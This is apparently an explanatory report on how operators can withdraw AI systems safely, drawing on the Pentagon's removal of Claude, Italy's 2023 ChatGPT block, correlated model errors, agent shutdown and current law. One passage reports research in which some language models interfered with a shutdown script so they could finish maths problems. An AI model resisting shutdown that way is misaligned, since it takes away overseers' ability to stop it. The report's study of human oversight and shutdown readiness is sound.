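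Accounts conflict over when Maven moved off Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several of the BBC's sources said that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran, according to the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. They described work in the military's main intelligence and data systems, such as sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets, which sounds very much like Maven.

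Palantir may have replaced Maven's main model by the summer while some units kept older tools that still used Claude. Or the BBC's sources may have meant other systems, among the tenth that had not yet moved. Michael was defending a policy he had helped to make, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so neither account deserves automatic trust. If even well-placed people disagree about whether a model is still helping to choose targets, an announcement that it has been switched off does not settle the question.

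### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two different laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process, and she permanently blocked the designation before her. She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). MeriTalk noted that her order left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

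The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. On 25 September it ruled two to one that the department "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

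Neither ruling obliged the Pentagon to bring Claude back, and the removal continued through both. If Anthropic wins in the end, the department could buy Claude again, but it would have to repeat the security approval, workflow setup and retraining.

### How little is known about the damage

The public evidence about operational harm from the removal is almost entirely opinion. Michael said the transition had "been great", and that people working with Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing one after integration would be painful. Analysts in the same BBC report thought the military might lose experience and flexibility because of the change.

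Michael's comparison may well be accurate, but it can't show that the removal did no harm. AI models improved quickly during those seven months. If the military stopped updating Claude once it decided to remove it, users were comparing a new model with an old Claude, and they might also have preferred a newer Claude to the old one. Users' preferences are also weak evidence about mistakes, as the analyst would find from her 200 checks.

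Vincent also quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform rather than the ban. The platform did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. Adding Claude under the same restrictions would not have solved this.

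Measuring the harm would require error rates and working times for the same tasks before, during and after the switch. The Pentagon may have such records for some systems, but it has not published them, and much of the work is secret. In Michigan, auditors could later check the payments one by one. Outside auditors are unlikely to check targets in Iran that way soon, so the lack of known harm is only weak evidence that little harm occurred.

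### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Economists have measured the effects of one sudden loss of an AI model. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, of Monash University, used the block as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' output with the change in other European countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected programmers everywhere.

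Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians' use of tools that disguise a user's location rose sharply. The researchers concluded that people quickly found ways around the block, and that finding them distracted people from work.

People still quote the 50% figure, but the same economists later found mixed effects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily data on over 36,000 users. After the block, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. These results deserve more weight because the sample is larger, and they don't support the claim that losing ChatGPT halved everyone's output.

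ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people had arranged their work around it, and those who had could often still access it. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effects of removing a model that has run inside an organisation's systems for years. Its most useful finding for anyone planning a withdrawal is probably that people evaded the restriction. People who lose a tool they like without getting a replacement will look for a way to keep using it, and the operator may then know less about how they use it than before.

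### The argument from dependence

The Claude case also bears on a wider worry about advanced AI. Once services rely on an AI system, removing it disrupts them, so operators hesitate to remove it even when there is evidence that it is unsafe. Dependence therefore weakens human oversight without anyone deciding to weaken it.

Services clearly come to rely on AI. Michael himself said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake. That dependence had grown in little more than a year, between Claude's approval for classified work and the order to remove it.

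How hard a system is to remove depends on how people use it. The State Department could replace a chatbot in days. The Pentagon needed seven months, but it finished while fighting a war. Much of the work was one-off approval, testing and retraining, so an organisation can make removal easier by doing some of it early.

The claim that operators will hesitate to remove a system they depend on is much harder to support. In this case the government knew that removal would be difficult and ordered it anyway. But it was acting on a dispute over who sets the limits on Claude's use, not on evidence that Claude was unsafe. Political leaders had staked their authority on winning that dispute, and they may accept disruption that an official with a worrying test result would not. The case shows that a determined operator can give up a system it depends on, but not that operators generally will.

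Public agencies sometimes hesitate to withdraw a system because they depend on it. The Dutch tax authority left its selection tools running while it tested them for discrimination, and Idaho kept using its budget tool after a judge had found it unconstitutional. But Australia's employment department took ten months to pause penalties that nobody depended on. Slow legal advice and unclear responsibility can also delay a withdrawal, so a delay doesn't prove that dependence caused it.

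Some hesitation is also reasonable. Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe, H the harm it would do if unsafe, and C the harm that removing it would do. Removal makes sense when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ H. If H is 100 and C is 1, an operator should remove the system once the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1%. If dependence raises C to 20, the threshold rises to 20%. The operator is then right to tolerate more risk, because removal would do more harm to the people who use the service.

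Oversight is even worse when the operator bears the loss from removing the system and other people suffer the harm from keeping it. Suppose the operator bears only a quarter of H. It then weighs a certain loss of 20 against a possible loss of 25, so it keeps the system until it is 80% sure that something is wrong. Between 20% and 80%, the operator keeps the system even though people as a whole would be better off without it. So the argument from dependence is strongest where the operator bears the loss from removal, the public bears most of the risk, and no court, regulator or auditor can step in.

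The Pentagon's case suggests that dependence may also weaken oversight by making courts reluctant to intervene. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The judges treated the technology's importance as a reason not to interfere with the department's choices. The department wanted to remove an AI model in this case, but a court might use the same reasoning to let a department keep one.

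Oversight also includes measures short of removing a system. An operator that can't yet do without a model can take it off the most dangerous tasks or have people check more of its output, though both measures require staff.

### Gradual loss of control, and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a much broader version of the argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose some of their reasons to care what people want. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Each replacement can be sensible on its own, and anyone who refuses may lose to a competitor who doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder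 to resist elsewhere, for instance when companies that no longer need workers lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

Competitive pressure adds to the simpler argument, and it appears to a small degree in the Pentagon's case. Analysts in the BBC's report worried about losing a mature technology during a rivalry with China. An operator in that position hesitates to remove a system partly because doing so would give a rival an advantage, and a rival that reasons the same way will hesitate too.

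Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted the paper's conclusion in an online reply. He did not find this kind of failure plausible if developers can make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. People could ask such assistants to look after their interests and warn them if they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, since an assistant that serves its user perfectly may be serving a company or ministry under pressure to cut people out.

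I find neither side's case settled by anything that has happened so far, and the dispute is partly beside the point for withdrawal.

 

Greenblatt's objection applies to AI systems that work as their users intend. The argument from dependence is about systems that may not work as intended, and an assistant with a hidden fault can't be relied on to warn anyone about it. His objection therefore weakens the argument that people could slowly lose control to well-behaved AI more than it weakens the argument for being able to switch off a faulty system.

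The Pentagon case does not fit the broader theory well either. The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude, but people kept and exercised control throughout. The company and the government disagreed about which of them should set the limits.

### When a rival model can fill the gap

The best reply to the argument from dependence is that relying on AI is different from relying on one model. People depend on electricity, yet a grid operator can shut down a dangerous power station if others can meet the demand. The Pentagon likewise stopped using Claude but kept using AI. Hours after Anthropic was blacklisted, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Michael said his main aim was now to have several models, since the leading model changes every month or even every week.

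The department could have several suppliers and still be unable to replace one of them. Michael also said that the models have different strengths depending on the mission. If each unit builds its workflows around the model that suits it best, it will depend on that model's supplier even though the department has others. Keeping a second model ready as a fallback costs money every year, since it must already have security approval, have been tested on the same workflows, and have a supplier with enough computing capacity for the extra work.

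The reply also fails if the rivals share the fault. Unlike the separated duplicate parts of an aircraft, rival models have a lot in common, because AI companies use similar methods to train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of a large number of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. The questions were exam-style, so the 60% figure can't be applied directly to dangerous faults, but it is a good reason not to treat rival models as independent.

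Suppose each model has a 5% chance in a given year of a fault serious enough to force its removal. In the first case, the faults are independent. In the second, there is a 2% chance of a fault that affects every model at once, and the rest of each model's risk is independent.

| Approved models | Chance of losing all of them, independent faults | Chance of losing all of them, some shared faults |
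|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Each extra supplier makes a total loss much less likely if the suppliers' faults are independent, but when faults are shared, the second supplier helps a good deal and the third hardly at all. Protecting against the remaining 2% requires a backup that isn't a language model, such as simpler software or trained people.

Some faults affect only one AI company, such as a bankruptcy or a stolen password, but rivals may share others, such as a vulnerability to tricks that make models ignore their safety training. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic came to apply partly to OpenAI as well. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted after a backlash from its staff and the public.

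## What shutdown readiness would require of advanced AI

A second supplier helps an organisation only if it knows how to stop using the first. Shutdown readiness is the preparation that lets an operator stop a system quickly without unacceptable harm to the people who depend on it. Most of this preparation is ordinary administrative work, which Arkansas, Michigan and the Dutch tax authority had not done when they needed it. Advanced AI makes some of that work harder.

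### What advanced AI changes

Idaho's budget tool served one programme, so its faults affected only that programme. Hospitals, councils and banks may all run services on the same frontier model, and they would lose those services on the same day if its developer withdrew it. Their fallbacks would also be weaker. If only one hospital loses its software, it can hire agency nurses and ask neighbouring hospitals to take some ambulances, but if 60 hospitals lose the same software on the same morning, they compete for the same agency nurses and their neighbours have no room for extra patients.

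Customers usually use AI models over the internet, on computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can cut off one customer, or all of them, within minutes. This is very useful when a model turns out to be dangerous, but customers who are cut off cannot keep an old copy running while they make other arrangements. With open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model, a customer can run its own copy for as long as it likes, and nobody can recall it.

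Shutting down AI agents adds a difficulty that was absent from the earlier cases. Agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and a shutdown can interrupt them partway through.

### "Deployment Corrections" and what developers have promised since

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early and unusually detailed plan for how a developer could restrict a model after releasing it. The plan follows the stages computer security teams use to handle break-ins: prepare, monitor, act and recover. A developer could block particular users, limit how many requests users can send, remove a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The milder measures are meant to make developers more willing to act early, since a full shutdown can break customers' services.

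O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to agree on a fallback in advance with customers whose work protects lives, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or people. They also wanted contracts to permit restrictions, because a developer that has promised near-constant service may otherwise feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

The plan relies heavily on allowlists, which name approved customers who keep access when everyone else loses it. An allowlist works well when strangers are misusing a model, because approved customers such as ambulance services are unlikely to be involved, but it works badly when the model itself is faulty, because the customers who stay connected are those for whom a wrong answer is most dangerous. In one of the plan's hypothetical scenarios, a model begins giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests between 1 and 2am. An automatic limit cuts off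 most customers, but the essential ones stay connected and keep receiving irrelevant answers. By 5am staff have concluded only that a hack has occurred. They shut the model down without knowing the cause and later find out that the model itself was responsible.

O'Brien and colleagues also predicted that customers' dependence would make developers slower to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but few customers had built anything on either. Their plan relies mostly on comparisons with other industries as evidence, and it lets each company decide who may order a stop. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later repeated the list of measures and stressed that the measures need thresholds and continuous monitoring to work.

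AI developers have made public commitments that cover parts of shutdown readiness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model when its risks are unacceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring back an old model, but Anthropic did not promise to keep old models running for customers.

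These commitments mostly concern when a developer will stop a model. They do little to help a hospital that needs a replacement the same day.

### Preparing the service

An operator that wants to stop a model has to know what depends on it. For each use, a list should record what the model does, who or what receives its output, and how long the service could run without it. The developer also needs a list of customers whose sudden loss of the model would endanger people. Staff can find forgotten uses by blocking the model for an hour at a quiet time and seeing what breaks. The main burden is upkeep, since the list goes out of date whenever somebody builds a new workflow. With such a list, Michigan's agency might have known that its evening fraud check relied on the ten-day employer hold.

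Each function on the list needs its own safe state. For a model that reads benefit applications, the safe state might be to continue existing payments and give urgent new applicants an advance. Choosing safe states costs little money, but it involves a good deal of argument because finance officials and claimants want different things. If an agency avoids that argument, its staff are left to choose in a hurry, as Michigan's staff did when they stopped payment on 640,000 claims.

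To keep a second model ready, an operator can send it a copy of, say, 2% of live requests, compare its answers with the first model's, and correct the prompts that fail. This adds roughly 2% to the computing bill if the models cost the same, and it also requires staff time and security approval. The second supplier must also promise enough computing capacity to handle a sudden switch, which may be the most expensive part. The Pentagon did much of this work only after it decided to remove Claude.

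Returning a system to an earlier version can do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which flooded the stock market with unintended orders. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which began running the old code too. The firm lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

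Where people are the fallback, the operator can use the backlog formula to work out how many it needs, then hold drills to check that they can do the work. A drill should last a full shift and include the catch-up work afterwards. The urgent-care centre in the West Midlands coped with its calls on paper in 2022 but expected to need six months to enter the records. Given the Polish colonoscopy results, drills should include feedback on what people missed. Drills take staff away from other work and slow the service that day.

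The staff also need legal permission to use a manual method for a limited period if the AI system stops. Without it, applications can be frozen, as they were in Arkansas. An agency can request this permission when it asks a regulator to approve the AI system. This will slow the original approval, and some agencies would need a change in the law.

Records make it possible to correct past decisions. For each case, the operator should keep the information the model received, its output, the exact version of the model and what a person then did. The version matters because developers update their models, and a fault may affect only the decisions made over a few weeks. With such records, staff can quickly list the affected cases. Services Australia had to open old files one by one and could not recalculate a third of the apportioned debts in its sample. Storage costs little, but a large store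 of sensitive records is itself a risk, as the Dutch fraud register was, so the operator needs strict limits on who can read the records and a date for deleting them.

Finally, an operator needs triggers, which are measurements or events that it has agreed in advance will lead to a stop, or at least to an urgent meeting. For each trigger, the operator should name the person who decides and a deputy in case that person is unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which let any worker on the production line stop it. Triggers will cause some false alarms, but not having them also does damage. Australia's employment department took ten months to pause cancellations that it could have paused safely on the first warning.

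### Stopping agents in mid-task

A chatbot that stops halfway leaves an unfinished answer, but an agent may leave a patient with a cancelled appointment and no new one booked. On average, the number of tasks in progress equals the number started each hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. If a hospital group's agents start 3,000 tasks an hour and each takes 20 minutes, a stop interrupts about 1,000 of them. If each takes eight hours, it interrupts 24,000. Improvements that let agents work alone for longer therefore mean that a sudden stop will leave more tasks unfinished.

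Database engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. They treat a short job as a transaction, which either happens completely or leaves no trace. This is impractical for long jobs, because other users would have to wait for them to finish. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job, which they called a saga, into steps and pairing each step with another that cancels its effect. An agent that moves appointments can cancel a reservation by releasing the slot, but it can only partly cancel a wrong text message by sending a corrected one.

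Some steps, such as giving a drug, cannot be reversed by a later step. An agent should leave these until as late as possible, and a person should approve them. The agent's software also has to record each step outside the agent before and after taking it, or nobody will know where the agent stopped. These measures slow the agent somewhat, and somebody has to write and test a reversing step for each action that can be reversed.

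What to do with an unfinished task depends on why the operator is stopping the agent.

| State of the task | Agent is sound but the operator is retiring it | Agent itself may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| It has changed nothing outside the agent | Cancel it and return the case to the queue | Cancel it and return the case to the queue |
| It has taken steps that staff can reverse | Let it finish if that takes minutes; otherwise hand it over | Stop it; a person reverses or completes the steps |
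| It has taken a step that nobody can reverse | Let it finish its records, then hand it over | Stop it; a person checks what happened before doing anything else |

An agent also holds accounts, passwords and digital tokens for other systems, and these stay active after the model is stopped. A job the agent scheduled for midnight may still run, and an intruder who has copied a token can keep using it. Michigan's agency made a similar mistake when it dismissed a contractor and left her access open. Each agent should therefore have its own accounts, separate from any employee's, and permissions that expire after an hour or so unless the operator renews them. Short permissions will sometimes interrupt good work, but they also ensure that a forgotten agent eventually loses its access.

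The order of shutdown steps depends on whether the agent is safe. If it is, the operator can stop giving it new tasks, let the short ones finish and then close its accounts. If it is unsafe, the operator should close its accounts first, even though this leaves unfinished tasks for staff to sort out. The operator must also find any other agents to which the first one has passed work.

The off switch should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a script meant to shut them down, so they could finish a set of maths problems. These artificial tests do not show how often this would happen in a real service. But closing the agent's accounts and stopping its servers from outside takes no more effort than asking it to stop, and works whether or not the agent cooperates.

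Operators can also take the milder step of removing an agent's ability to act while still letting it read and draft, so that a person carries out each action. This keeps the agent partly useful during an investigation, as long as there are enough people to carry out the actions.

### An AI triage assistant in 60 hospitals

Suppose that 60 hospitals use the same AI assistant, built on one developer's model. An update makes it underrate serious infections in patients over 75. The hospitals drew up the plan below before they adopted the assistant. The example and its numbers are invented.

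| Function | Safe state | Fallback | Capacity at each hospital | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | A nurse looks at everyone on arrival | Nurses with a standard paper scale | 10 patients an hour for each nurse | Twice the usual rate of badly underrated patients across the network, or one linked death | Senior doctor on duty for one hospital; network medical director for all |
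| Advises people at home | No AI advice; a message lists danger signs and gives the emergency number | Nurses on a phone line | 60 of the usual 300 callers a day | Any stop of the ranking function, until staff have checked the advice | Network medical director |
| Summarises patients' notes | Doctors read the original notes | A second model, once tested | All patients, with about 5 extra minutes each | Factual errors in more than 2% of checked summaries | Head of the department |
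| Books scans and follow-up visits, as an agent | Existing bookings stand | Clerks | 80 of the usual 200 bookings a day | Any change that the agent's records do not explain | IT manager on duty, at any hour |

The ranking function most urgently needs a fallback. Each hospital receives 18 emergency patients an hour for eight busy hours and 6 an hour for the rest of the day. One triage nurse is enough while the assistant is working. Without the assistant, that nurse falls behind by 8 patients an hour, so 64 people are waiting for triage when the busy period ends. The nurse then catches up by 4 an hour and clears the queue just as the next busy period starts. A second nurse during the busy hours would prevent the queue, but the network would need 60 extra nurses at once, one for each hospital. If all the hospitals planned to use the same agency and it has 15 nurses free, 45 hospitals have no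 working fallback, even if each plan looked sound on its own.

The services in the table also affect one another. When the advice service stops, 240 callers a day at each hospital get no advice. If one in ten of them comes in instead, the emergency department has 24 extra patients, 10% more than usual, on the day it is ranking patients by hand. A hospital that tested each fallback separately would miss this.

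Using one model in many places helps faults show up sooner, but a network that does not pool its reports loses this benefit and still has the disadvantages of a shared model. Suppose the assistant badly underrates 2 in 1,000 patients before the update, which doubles that rate. A single hospital with 240 patients a day would see about one such mistake a day instead of one every two days, and would need almost three weeks to be fairly sure (an excess of three standard deviations) that this was not bad luck. Sixty hospitals that pool their reports would see about 58 a day instead of 29, and could be equally sure in about eight hours. In practice it would take longer, since a patient wrongly sent home may not come back for days.

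The people in the last column can't prevent the developer from withdrawing the model. That could end all four functions at once, including the booking agent, which has nothing wrong with it. The hospitals' contract should therefore require the developer to phone them before withdrawing the model, if there is time, and to offer a tested alternative. The developer should still be free to stop the model without asking, because it may know of a danger that the hospitals can't see.

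A doctor on duty should be able to return her own hospital to nurse triage without permission, but only the medical director should be able to turn the assistant back on. Restarting needs more authority because a mistaken restart exposes patients to a fault that staff already suspected, while a mistaken stop in one hospital makes some patients wait longer.

### What current laws and standards require

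The EU's AI Act has strict rules on stopping a system but very few on what should replace it. For systems that the law classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". That phrase covers only the system itself and not the people who depend on it, such as hospital patients. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust.

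Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The rule makes no exception for services without a fallback. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months, but six months would often be too short for redress. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations went on for 27 months, so an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost those covering most of that time.

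The European Commission's *Article 20* also requires suppliers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately if they have reason to think it breaks the Act. Authorities can remove a system over formal failings such as missing documents, but according to the European Commission's *Article 83*, they first set a deadline for fixing them. This gives hospitals or agencies time to prepare if they are told about the deadline.

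Few of these duties apply yet, because an amending law, which Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties of organisations using high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include emergency triage and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. But the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

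In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to recommending the practices above. NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, advises organisations to set thresholds for deactivating a system, plan backups, consider the effects on everything connected to it, preserve evidence and set criteria for turning it back on. It also lists the study of the A-level algorithm's imprint as further reading on what remains after a system has gone. But the framework is voluntary, gives no numbers for thresholds or capacity, and is under revision. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a version in April 2026 for services such as power and water. One example given by ANSI (2026), the US standards body, is AI that degrades gracefully in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors.

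In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards within a year for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine access to benefits or medical care. The safeguards include human review for people affected and, where practicable, a fail-safe. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any system that falls short. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' versions to the same decade of advocacy, so the basic approach has survived a change of president.

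OMB does not explain how to discontinue a system safely, but it allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a safeguard if complying would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This waiver turns the argument from dependence into a rule. OMB sensibly requires written reasons, a yearly renewal and a public summary, but an agency can renew a waiver indefinitely without having to build a fallback. A better rule would make each renewal conditional on progress towards a fallback.

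The OMB rules also exclude software that follows only rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was ordinary arithmetic, so a federal agency could run a very similar system without these safeguards.

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring firms to prepare to replace a supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, a firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently, and identify alternatives. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects plans for an orderly exit and for a "stressed" one, such as after a supplier's collapse. British firms must also set a maximum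 tolerable level of disruption for each important service, and show that they can stay within it in a severe but plausible event.

A hospital could adopt that last idea almost unchanged. It would decide that no emergency patient may wait more than 15 minutes for an initial assessment, then work out how many nurses this takes. The weakness of financial exit plans for this purpose is that moving to another supplier usually takes months. An unsafe AI model may have to stop within the hour, so the firm also needs a way to keep operating until the move is complete.

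The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which came close to becoming law, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly shut down training and every copy they controlled. Developers would also have had to describe when they would carry out a full shutdown and consider whether it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". They can consider this only if they know which customers run critical infrastructure, so the bill would have given them a reason to keep the list described earlier.

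Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky work. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but contains no shutdown requirement. A narrower bill for utilities, described in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), would have required that qualified staff be able to override automated decisions and that high-risk systems have a safety plan before going live. Its sponsor had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

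A hospital or welfare office can therefore comply with most of these texts without a working fallback. Only the financial rules clearly require a tested alternative, and they do not apply to hospitals or welfare offices.

### Is spare capacity worth paying for?

Keeping people ready to replace an AI system can seem to defeat the purpose of buying it. Adding a second triage nurse in every busy period at the 60 hospitals would take 175,200 hours a year and cost $10.5 million at $60 an hour. If there is a 5% chance each year of a 30-day withdrawal, the money is well spent only if the extra nurses do at least $210 million worth of good when it happens, or nearly $490 for each of the 432,000 patients who would arrive during it. They might, because a missed infection can kill. But a hospital could reasonably think it would save more lives by spending the money on something else.

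Training existing staff costs much less than keeping spare staff idle. If each hospital gives four nurses from other departments two days of triage practice a year, the network spends about $230,000. The training is worth the money if it provides about $11 of benefit per patient during a withdrawal. Moving these nurses to triage would leave their usual patients waiting, so the plan should list which clinics to postpone. The objection to spare capacity is therefore weak when applied to a small trained reserve, though it remains strong against a full duplicate workforce.

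### When the fallback is worse than the fault

A flawed AI system may still be better than the people or software that would replace it. The break-even rule accounts for this, but its totals can obscure who is harmed. In the triage example, suppose unaided nurses miss 6 in 1,000 urgent patients. The faulty assistant misses 3 in 1,000 of those aged 75 or under, but 30 in 1,000 of those over 75, who make up a tenth of urgent patients.

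| Response | Missed per 1,000 urgent patients | Missed per 1,000 urgent patients over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the assistant on | 5.7 | 30 |
| Nurses rank everyone | 6.0 | 6 |
| Nurses rank patients over 75, the assistant ranks the rest | 3.3 | 6 |

Leaving the faulty assistant on is slightly better on average than switching it off, but it is very bad for old people. Switching it off only for them is much better than either option, but this works only if the hospitals know which patients the fault affects. In the first hours they may not know, in which case nurses should see every patient until someone has checked how well the assistant works for other groups.

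The objection will probably get stronger as AI models improve, because unaided people will more often perform worse than a flawed model. The best fallback will then more often be another model, which increases the risk that the fallback shares the original's fault. Operators could keep people ready to take over the few functions where mistakes can be fatal and rely on a second model for the rest.

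For some uses, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues note that for decisions such as launching a nuclear weapon, it may be wiser to limit the AI's role from the start than to plan for its removal.

### Which practices have been tested

Stopping a system on a trigger has the best record. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when prices fall by a set amount, and they did so four times in March 2020. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically on abnormal readings. O'Brien and colleagues report that Amazon adapted the Andon cord so that customer service staff could pull a defective product from sale. In each case, engineers or regulators had worked out a safe state beforehand, so these examples are evidence that triggers work when stopping is safe.

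Software companies have tested automatic replacement thoroughly. Netflix's Chaos Monkey switches off the company's own servers at random during normal operation, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss. But the replacement servers run the same software, so Chaos Monkey does not test the harder change a hospital faces when it moves to a different AI model or to nurses.

The evidence on people as a fallback is weaker. The colonoscopy studies tested doctors without their AI software and found mixed results, and hospitals have worked manually during outages, but in worse conditions than a planned withdrawal. Legal fallbacks have been tested in practice at least twice. In Idaho, people kept their earlier budgets, and the Dutch student-finance agency could lawfully draw names at random. The Pentagon has replaced one frontier model with another on a large scale, but this took seven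 months and no error rates have been published.

Steps that cancel earlier ones are routine in ordinary software, where programmers know in advance which steps a job can take. An agent chooses its own steps, so someone has to prepare for many more combinations of them. There seems to be no published test in which an operator stopped thousands of working agents across several organisations and counted what they left unfinished.

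No one appears to have tested all these practices together in a public service. The 60 hospitals in the example could start by switching the assistant off at one of them for a single announced day, with extra doctors present. They could count the missed patients, measure waiting times, and check how many records still had to be entered a week later.
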